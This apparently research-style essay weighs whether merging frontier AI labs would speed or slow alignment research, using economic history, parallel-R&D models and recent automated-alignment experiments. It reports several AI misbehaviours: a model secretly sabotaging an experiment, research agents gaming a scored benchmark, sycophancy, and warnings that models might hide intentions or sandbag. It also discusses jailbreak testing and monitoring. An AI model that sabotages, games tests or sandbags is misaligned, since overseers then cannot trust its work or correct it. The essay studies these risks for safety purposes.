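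How far the result applies to alignment depends on why innovation fell, which we can't tell from a fall in patents. If the merged companies closed duplicate projects, they may have lost patents without losing much useful knowledge, and a merged alignment group would benefit from doing the same. If they invented less because they had fewer competitors, the effect on alignment could be smaller, since companies earn less directly from alignment research than from a new drug. But if scientists left or spent months adjusting to new managers, the same could happen to alignment researchers.

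Watzinger and Schnitzer studied the reverse case in *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation*. AT&T's Bell System dominated the American telephone business until 1984, when an antitrust settlement separated its local telephone companies from the rest. They compared telecommunications patents with patents in other technologies before and after the breakup, to avoid attributing a general rise in patenting to the breakup. American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19%, mainly because of companies unrelated to Bell. The comparison could be misleading if something else, such as the spread of digital technology, affected telecommunications more than other fields at the same time.

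AT&T kept most of Bell Labs after the breakup, so the result doesn't show that Bell's own researchers would have been more productive in smaller labs. For alignment, the result is more relevant to outside researchers. Before the breakup, Bell's telephone companies bought most of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, which left other inventors with few customers. A merged AI developer could similarly hold back outside alignment researchers by refusing them access to the only frontier models. If it gave them good access, the comparison with Bell would be much weaker.

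### Mentors, managers and lost time

A merger wouldn't increase the number of experienced researchers. Suppose that 20 of the three companies' 85 alignment researchers are experienced enough to supervise others, and that each newcomer takes up 10% of a mentor's time for a year. If the group grew as fast as the field, by 21% a year, its 18 newcomers would take up 9% of the mentors' time. If the group doubled in a year, its 85 newcomers would take up 43%.

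The total would be the same if those newcomers joined three separate companies, so a shortage of mentors limits how quickly the field can grow however it is organized. A merger would let a newcomer interested in a particular problem work with the best mentor from any of the three companies. But the mentors might have less time. Mongeon and colleagues mention evidence from Flemish universities that supervising young scientists in well-funded departments may have reduced senior colleagues' output. Aagaard and colleagues describe a related concern that the leaders of big groups become "science managers" who do little research or mentoring.

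Management quality could matter more than any of this. In a discussion of whether to centralize AI development, one commenter argued that a badly run organization with ten times the budget could make substantially less progress than a well-run one. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire and promote, which experiments to run, how to fix failed training runs and how teams share what they learn. The commenter expected a single project to be managed worse than the best of several competing ones, and guessed that merging all AI development immediately would slow it down.

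The commenter's claim about budgets is plausible if returns diminish. If output grows with the square root of the budget, an organization with ten times the money produces 3.2 times as much under equally good management. It would fall behind the smaller organization if its managers got less than about a third as much out of the same resources. Without diminishing returns, its managers would have to get less than a tenth as much, which is harder to believe. In the earlier example of four secretive labs and a λ of 0.5, a merger doubles what any one lab knows, so managers half as effective would cancel the gain.

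On the other hand, the best-run company's managers might take charge of everyone, which would help researchers who now work for worse managers. But nobody can be sure in advance whose managers would end up in charge, and researchers on a badly run team would no longer have a rival company to move to. One of the essay's authors tentatively agreed that a merger might slow development, but could imagine changing their mind if the single project had far more compute.

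Even a well-managed merger would take time to speed up research. Researchers would have to move their experiments to new systems, agree on security rules and learn who makes decisions. Some would probably leave. The table assumes that the transition lasts a year and reduces that year's research by a quarter. It shows when the merged organization's total output would catch up with what its parts would have produced separately.

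| Lasting increase in research output after the transition | Time until the merger breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years and 6 months |
| 25% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year and 6 months |
| 100% | 1 year and 3 months |

If the most important alignment work has to happen within two years, a merger that raises output by less than 25% would do more harm than good under these assumptions. A shorter transition would help. The new organization could at first leave existing teams and their managers in place and open its models and unpublished results to all its researchers. They would then get some of the benefits of a merger before most of the disruption.

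## What is lost when independent groups become one?

A merger leaves fewer groups that choose their own research directions and fewer skilled outsiders who can find a developer's mistakes. Either loss can happen without the other. A merged organization could fund ten different approaches but let nobody outside check the results, or it could give hundreds of outsiders access to its models while putting all its own researchers on one method.

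### The case for parallel attempts

In the 1950s the US Air Force often had to choose an aircraft design before anyone knew which would work. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) examined whether the Air Force should fund several competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development and choose among them later. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which alternative was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

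*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from a 1961 article by Nelson. Building and flying a prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it can finish a good design as long as at least one of them is good.

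| Prototypes built at once | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| 3 | 78% | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it lowers the risk of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%. If every month of waiting costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

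Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype and start a second only if the first was poor, then a third if the second was poor too. This would cost $80 million on average, less than any option in the table, but it would take 66 months. Building them in sequence is the better plan only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Parallel attempts therefore make the most sense for urgent problems, and alignment is urgent if researchers have to solve it before models become much more capable.

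Alignment research also fits Nelson's conditions fairly well. Nobody knows which approach will work on much more capable systems, and a first test on a small model costs far less than a full-scale one. So it would make sense to try many methods on small models and test only a few at larger scale, although small tests can mislead.

However, in Nelson's example a single buyer pays for all the prototypes. The example shows that someone should fund parallel attempts, which a merged organization could do. Nelson also concluded more broadly that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts," but competition can produce too many attempts as well as too few. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but that competing firms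 may duplicate more than they should. The current number of AI companies is not necessarily the right number of alignment programs.

### Attempts that fail together

Suppose four labs each have a 20% chance of solving an alignment problem, and their chances are independent. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%.

Now suppose that half the time the labs succeed or fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same assumption. In those cases four attempts are no better than one, and the chance of success is 20%. In the other half it is still 59%. The average is about 40%. More generally, if c is the share of the time that the labs' results are tied together, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

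0.59 − 0.39c

By the earlier formula for a problem that will take between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, a lab of 40 people has a 20% chance of solving it within a year, and a merged lab of 160 that puts everyone on one approach has a 40% chance. If four labs of 40 work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If their results are tied half the time, meaning that they all succeed or all fail together, that chance falls to about 40%. On these figures, merging is better only if the labs' results are tied more than about half the time.

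Nobody has measured c for alignment research, but there are reasons to think it isn't close to zero. The companies train similar models in similar ways, and their researchers read the same papers and sometimes move between companies. Two teams came up with inoculation prompting at about the same time. Many safety plans also depend on reading a model's written reasoning to see what it intends to do. If models learned to leave their real intentions out of that text, these plans would fail at every company at once.

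A merger would probably raise c further, because everyone would share managers, code and tests. If the organization also used many copies of one AI model as researchers, those copies could make the same mistakes.

### What draws researchers to unpopular approaches

A field can have many independent groups and still have too few approaches, if everyone picks the most promising one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community could avoid this.

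Imagine 100 researchers choosing between two methods. Method A has a 62% chance of working if all 100 work on it, and a 60% chance if 80 do. Method B has a 20% chance if the other 20 work on it. Putting everyone on A gives a 62% chance of success, while splitting them 80 to 20 gives a 68% chance that at least one method works. But researchers who only ask which method is more likely to work will all choose A.

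Kitcher argued that ambition can correct this. Suppose a method that works earns 100 points of credit, shared equally among everyone who worked on it. With the 80–20 split, someone working on A can expect 0.75 points on average, and someone working on B can expect 1 point. An ambitious researcher may therefore choose B even while believing that A is more likely to work.

Scientists usually give credit only to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that this rule leads more researchers to choose the most promising method than rewarding every success would. In the same example, suppose each method is equally likely to succeed first if both work. Researchers on A can then expect 0.68 points and those on B 0.70, so they have little reason to switch. Strevens thought this was roughly what society should want, because a second solution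 to a solved problem adds little.

That last assumption is doubtful for alignment. If the first solution might stop working on more capable models, a second solution that works differently would be very valuable, and the priority rule would reward it too little.

In a merged organization, researchers would depend on one group of managers for their pay, promotions and compute, so they would have a strong reason to work on whatever those managers liked. This would matter because the managers would have to guess each method's chance of success. If they knew the chances were 60% and 20%, they could assign 80 people to one method and 20 to the other, regardless of anyone's ambition. Managers of separate companies can guess differently, and a researcher whose idea one company rejects can take it to another.

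Credit also has limits as a way of spreading researchers across different approaches, because it depends on other people seeing the work, and companies keep some results secret. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI may already depend more on a manager's opinion than on a reputation in the field. If so, a merger would change less than Kitcher's argument suggests.

### When everyone hears the same bad news

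Merging labs would also let researchers hear about one another's results sooner. That normally helps, but Zollman (2007) found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that it can make a community less reliable.

In Zollman's computer model, scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one, whose success rate they don't. The new method is slightly better. In each round, everyone uses the method they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the scientists they hear from. If the first tests of the new method happen to go badly and everyone hears about them, everyone may go back to the old method. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some will miss the bad news and keep testing the new method.

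Communities in which each scientist heard from all the others agreed fastest, but they settled on the worse method more often than communities in which each scientist heard from only two neighbors.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses the history of stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that bacteria cause many ulcers. Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication, because scientists who are slow to change their minds keep testing an idea after others have dropped it. But scientists who were both stubborn and isolated took too long to agree on anything.

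The result holds only in some conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model with a much wider range of settings. Less communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. In other settings, communities in which everyone heard everything were about as reliable as less connected ones, and faster.

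The size of the difference between the methods matters because a small difference often produces misleading results. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. A lab that tries the new method 1,000 times has about a 46% chance of seeing fewer than 500 successes, which would make the new method look worse than the old one. If the new method works 55% of the time, that chance falls below 0.1%, and labs will have almost no misleading results to pass on.

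Some alignment results are clearly in the second group, such as the large effect of inoculation prompting on emergent misalignment. But Zollman's warning applies when few teams can work on frontier models and they can afford few full-scale experiments, as is the case in alignment. If everyone accepted the result of one failed $28 million comparison, work on a method might stop for years.

The risk comes from communication between teams, not from shared ownership. Separate labs that publish everything immediately would run the same risk, and a merged lab could avoid it by requiring some teams to continue their own work for a fixed time whatever the others found. Secrecy is not a good remedy because it wastes so much work.

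### Do small teams have more original ideas?

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 to see whether people who later built on each one treated it as a new starting point or as an addition to what was already there.

For a given paper, they counted three groups of later papers. Let i be the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only works in its reference list. The disruption score is:

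D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

If the three numbers are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means later authors cite the paper but not its predecessors. A score below zero means more of them cite it with its predecessors than without them.

D fell as teams grew, and the difference was greatest among the most influential papers. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work and got attention quickly. Small teams drew on older, less popular ideas, and any influence they had came later. Most of the pattern also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it wasn't simply that more original people prefer small teams.

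Critics have since found serious problems with the score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) showed in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the score falls as reference lists get longer, because each extra reference gives later authors another chance to cite one of the paper's predecessors. In their analysis, team size had a very small effect, and among teams of eight or more, larger teams scored slightly higher. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* that a paper gets a perfect score of 1 if the database is missing its reference list, because j and k are then both zero. They were studying changes over time, but missing references could also distort comparisons of team size.

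Even if the original finding is right, it has little bearing on mergers. In the study, a team is the group of people who wrote a single paper together. As with grants, a merger would change the size of these teams only if the new managers replaced many small projects with a few large ones.

### Rivals with a reason to look for faults

A developer can miss problems in its own model, just as writers miss their own typos, or it may find a problem and decide not to mention it. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that competing developers have both the skill and the incentive to expose one another's faults. If all Western developers became one project, fewer people outside it would have both. For example, they say it would probably be easier for a single project to give an AI system a secret loyalty to some person or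 group without anyone noticing.

Hadshar and Davidson also argue that competition can sometimes improve safety. A company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, or make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. They don't claim that this outweighs the pressure to cut corners. They think it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. That concern is separate from how much alignment research gets done.

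There is some sign that AI developers compete over their safety reputations. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked developers publicly and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, so a company can evidently tolerate a bad ranking. If the American companies merged, the index could still compare the merged company with developers such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, both of which also failed.

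### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run.

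OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best models at keeping a secret password, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it couldn't.

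In Anthropic's tests, all the OpenAI models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, flattering or agreeing with users too readily, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic was also concerned that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Engadget groups o4-mini with o3 as in line with Anthropic's own models, but Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists it among the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

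OpenAI said it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found, though a company would have reason to say that whether or not it was true. OpenAI also said that some of Anthropic's tests covered situations its own did not, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior." According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic believed that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for tests.

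The exercise also showed OpenAI that the program grading one of its jailbreak tests made mistakes. The Claude models looked weaker than o3 on that test until OpenAI corrected for the mistakes, after which they did about equally well. A company that uses a grading program only on its own models may not notice the program's faults.

The results are not a fair ranking of the models. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people looking for weaknesses in particular models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude, which may have had different weaknesses. OpenAI also had only black-box access to the Claude models. By the time the results appeared, GPT-5 had replaced the tested OpenAI models as the company's newest. An alignment team inside a merged organization could have tested each model before its release, with access to its weights.

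Relations between the companies were also fragile. Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms of use, according to a summary of the Techzine article.

The companies came close to a second round. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that early in 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have been able to query the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data.

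The companies abandoned the deal, and the reason isn't public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests some plausible obstacles. A company that lets a rival test its model gives away information about the model's abilities and weak points. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. And if a company released a model after a rival had warned in writing that it was dangerous, the warning could be used against it in court. Elon Musk, who suggested a similar testing plan, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous."

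That threat of liability could help by making a warning hard to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason not to ask for one. Ehsan adds that two dominant companies might approve each other's models without making them much safer.

A company can sometimes test a rival's models without the rival's agreement. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a team that included Anthropic staff ran simulated workplace scenarios on models from six developers. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. The team had adjusted the scenario while testing a few models, including Gemini, so this figure can't be fairly compared with other models' results. But people connected with a competitor did find a specific fault that Google could now look for.

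Outside testers who aren't rivals can do some of this work too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has published 78 reports on how models from different companies perform on its safety tests. These testers don't gain customers when a model fails, but they often need a company's permission to see anything beyond its public product. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes doubts about the evaluators' independence.

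A merger would make outside evaluators such as METR more dependent. It would also end testing between the merged companies. Their former employees could still test one another's models as colleagues, and might do it better with more access and fewer legal obstacles, but they would lose the ability to publish findings that their employer disliked.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already working together more closely without merging. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with the other two, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three hope to start a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If all three adopt the same tests, those tests will miss the same problems at each company.

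### Can one organization keep rival teams?

Supporters of a merger can reply that one organization can avoid these losses by setting up competing teams and protecting them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a US government project might do this. Each alignment approach would get its own team, since nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly and could combine if one direction looked especially promising.

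To provide checks, the same plan includes internal auditors and a group that estimates the risks and is separate from the people managing them. Staff could dispute a safety decision anonymously through a representative. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

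Companies already do a little of this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. A merged organization could easily keep the internal review, but the external review would still require capable outsiders who are given access.

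The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of one organization paying for several approaches. In May 1942, American officials were supporting five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, they continued four into production. They also developed two bomb designs, one using uranium and one using plutonium.

No one could tell in advance which methods would succeed. Scherer notes that their apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the two favorites were gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the centrifuge, which spins it. Diffusion helped produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and officials canceled its production plant in November 1942. A project that relied only on the centrifuge would have failed,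 although poorer countries later preferred that method.

The bomb designs are a similar case. The laboratory at Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its scientists discovered that this wouldn't work with the plutonium that reactors produced. A small group at the laboratory had been studying another design, which used explosives to crush the plutonium from all sides. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized the laboratory around that design. A single organization had continued to study an unpopular idea, and could then move many people onto it quickly.

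The Manhattan Project's leaders had paid little attention to thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium that the physicist Philip Abelson was developing separately for the Navy. In 1944 Oppenheimer realized that Abelson's method could partly enrich uranium before it went to the other plants, and the Army quickly built a plant to use it. The method was available because Abelson had continued to work on it outside the project, with separate funding.

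Several things kept the project's teams apart at first. They started out at different universities, under senior scientists who believed in their own methods. Ernest Lawrence worked on electromagnetic separation at Berkeley, Harold Urey on gaseous diffusion at Columbia and Arthur Compton on plutonium at Chicago. Different industrial companies later ran the main plants. The government was also willing to spend enormous amounts, so it could support one method without abandoning all the others. Even so, the same few officials decided which methods to continue.

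Central control also made it easier to combine methods. None of the enrichment methods worked well enough alone in 1945, so the Manhattan Project passed uranium from one plant to the next, enriching it further each time. Competing companies would have found that hard to arrange. Central control could help alignment research in the same way if the best protection turns out to combine several imperfect methods from different labs.

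CERN kept its rival teams much further apart. Its largest collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which study the same kinds of collisions using different magnet designs. Each cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs, and about 3,000 scientists work on each. On July 4, 2012, the two teams announced that they had each found a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson, and their measurements of its mass were almost the same. Physicists believed the result much sooner than they would have if only one team had found it.

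Each team elects its own leaders and keeps its results from the other team until they are ready. Most of the scientists work for universities and national laboratories around the world, which also paid for much of the equipment. CERN's managers run the collider, but they can't promote or fire most of the people on either team. So a physicist has little to fear from pointing out a mistake in the other team's result.

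Two detectors can still both be wrong, because a mistake in the beam or the simulation software they share could affect both. Coincidence can also mislead both teams. In December 2015, both saw hints of another new particle, about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson. Physicists wrote hundreds of papers about it before more data showed in 2016 that the hints had been a coincidence.

A typical AI merger would look more like the Manhattan Project than CERN, because one management would control everyone's pay and compute. Management could easily break promises to protect rival teams, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found when it asked for the compute it had been promised. Hadshar and Davidson likewise argue that checks on a single project would depend on policy rather than the need to survive against competitors. The founders could reduce the risk by giving each team its own budget for several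 years and paying some teams through universities or a separate public fund, but the more they did this, the less time and money merging would save.

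## Do AI systems that do research change the answer?

Bell Labs, the Manhattan Project and CERN all relied on human researchers, who take years to train and can't be copied. An AI developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow and use them as automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks with little human help. Compute then provides research labor as well as running experiments, so the organization with the most compute and the best model also has most of the researchers.

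AI systems that do research strengthen the case for a merger because a single management could move an enormous workforce of them onto alignment within days. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a merged organization might not have a different model of similar ability to catch them.

### How much research do AI systems do now?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete tasks from researchers without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the increase may come from better choices of task.

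Coding agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at customer prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. This growth fits Emberson's estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, though long running times don't prove that the work was good. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

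People still made most of the important decisions. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said its staff set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop." They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key ideas for Astra's successor.

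Anthropic uses a different measure of automation, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude led. That share was about 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reports. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely alone. Copies of Claude rated how automated each task was, which makes the 26% figure less reliable.

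METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models' scores on well-specified tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Alignment teams elsewhere therefore can't use that evidence to learn how to use agents better. A merger would give its members access to such evidence.

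All these figures describe AI research in general. Agents might do much better or worse at alignment, where success is often harder to define.

### Two experiments on alignment problems

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested agents on a problem from scalable oversight. The task was to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for people trying to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The team measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

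(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a student that gets 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. However, the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which helped them fit their methods to that test.

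The results only partly carried over to other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew. Both models in the main experiment were small, with half a billion and four billion weights.

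The agents cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On coding problems, where they were supposed to train a model to recognize correct programs, they ran the programs instead.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner covered more of the field in a later experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which addressed ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on small open-weight models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on several benchmarks but did not know about another that the team held back.

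For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence than the first experiment's, because the agents could not have tuned their methods to the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers had ideas for. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

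The improvements may also have weakened the models' general abilities. The team rejected methods that clearly did so, but its check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer would want to know whether those losses were real before using the methods in a product.

The most relevant test for a merger involved a model that outsiders couldn't have used, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, tried to correct all ten failures in that version and tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

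### Who would have the researchers?

A merger of the frontier developers would include between 14% and 42% of the field's human researchers, but a much larger share of its research labor once agents do most of the work. By a rough estimate, Anthropic spends $300 million a quarter on compute for safety research. At $22 per agent-hour, that would buy 13.6 million hours, enough to run about 6,200 agents day and night for the quarter, while a nonprofit with $1 million a year for compute could run five.

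An agent isn't equivalent to one of the field's about 600 human researchers, and experiments on large models would cost far more than $22 an hour. But the frontier developers would still have most of the labor for any problem that agents can handle.

Automation also raises the return on compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the progress if the number of people is fixed, but ten times the progress if agents supply the labor and their number grows with the compute. Crowding and human review would reduce the gain, but automation still makes a promise to reserve compute for alignment more valuable and breaking it more harmful.

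The human talent a merger would bring together matters less for problems with a clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs of AI agents from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents made faster progress when each started with a different broad direction, so someone who understands the field may still be useful for dividing up the work.

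Copies of a model avoid some of the delays that Brooks's law describes. A new copy doesn't need a month of training from a colleague, can read the other copies' findings in minutes, and can switch projects easily. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a run on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 23.3% of the possible gain to 17.1%. This was a single run, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests that communication can help automated researchers without taking up most of their time.

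Agents also keep records of failed experiments, which people rarely publish. A merged organization could give its agents these records from every member company, so the agents would repeat fewer failures. Wen and colleagues point out that the records could also help train future automated researchers.

Someone still has to combine the results. A method that reduces deception may increase sycophancy, or need more compute than a production system has available. Agents are still weak at some of the engineering this requires, and the disappointing test on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method that succeeds in a small experiment may not usefully improve a commercial model.

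### Who checks the work?

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment produced 1,601 methods across all their runs. Checking one method per working day would take one person more than six years. The 85 researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could finish in 19 working days if they did nothing else. To make checking easier, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, but people still had to read the papers.

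Anthropic already relies on AI for most of its monitoring. According to IT之家, one of its systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and only about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

Checking can be difficult even in mathematics, where the rules are clear. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers in October 2026, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Many of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, but nobody has a comparable program for deciding whether a safety argument is right.

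If people have to do a fifth of the work themselves at their old pace, research can go at most five times as fast, however many agents they use. If they have to do a twentieth, the limit is 20 times as fast. For this reason, OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

A merger wouldn't create more reviewers, but it would let the existing ones check a method once instead of four times when agents at four companies had each discovered it. Managers could also send the most important results to the people best able to judge them. This could save a lot of reviewers' time if agents often find the same things. But a merged organization that kept its methods secret would lose outside reviewers just as their time became more valuable.

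Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about work that researchers can test through experiments or formal proof. For example, they can measure whether a training method reduces lying on a set of questions. Conceptual research is harder to check. An AI agent might argue that a model which behaves well in every test will continue to do so when it could take control from its operators. Nobody can safely test that claim, and several expert reviewers might find a bad argument for it convincing.

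Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable work first and using it to make the rest easier to judge. Researchers could develop better ways of supervising AI, studying its internal activity and predicting how its behavior will change in new situations. They could then judge a conceptual argument partly by its content and partly by what they knew about the system that produced it. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of doing this safely, but warns that a model secretly pursuing its own goals might sabotage the research or deliberately perform below its abilities.

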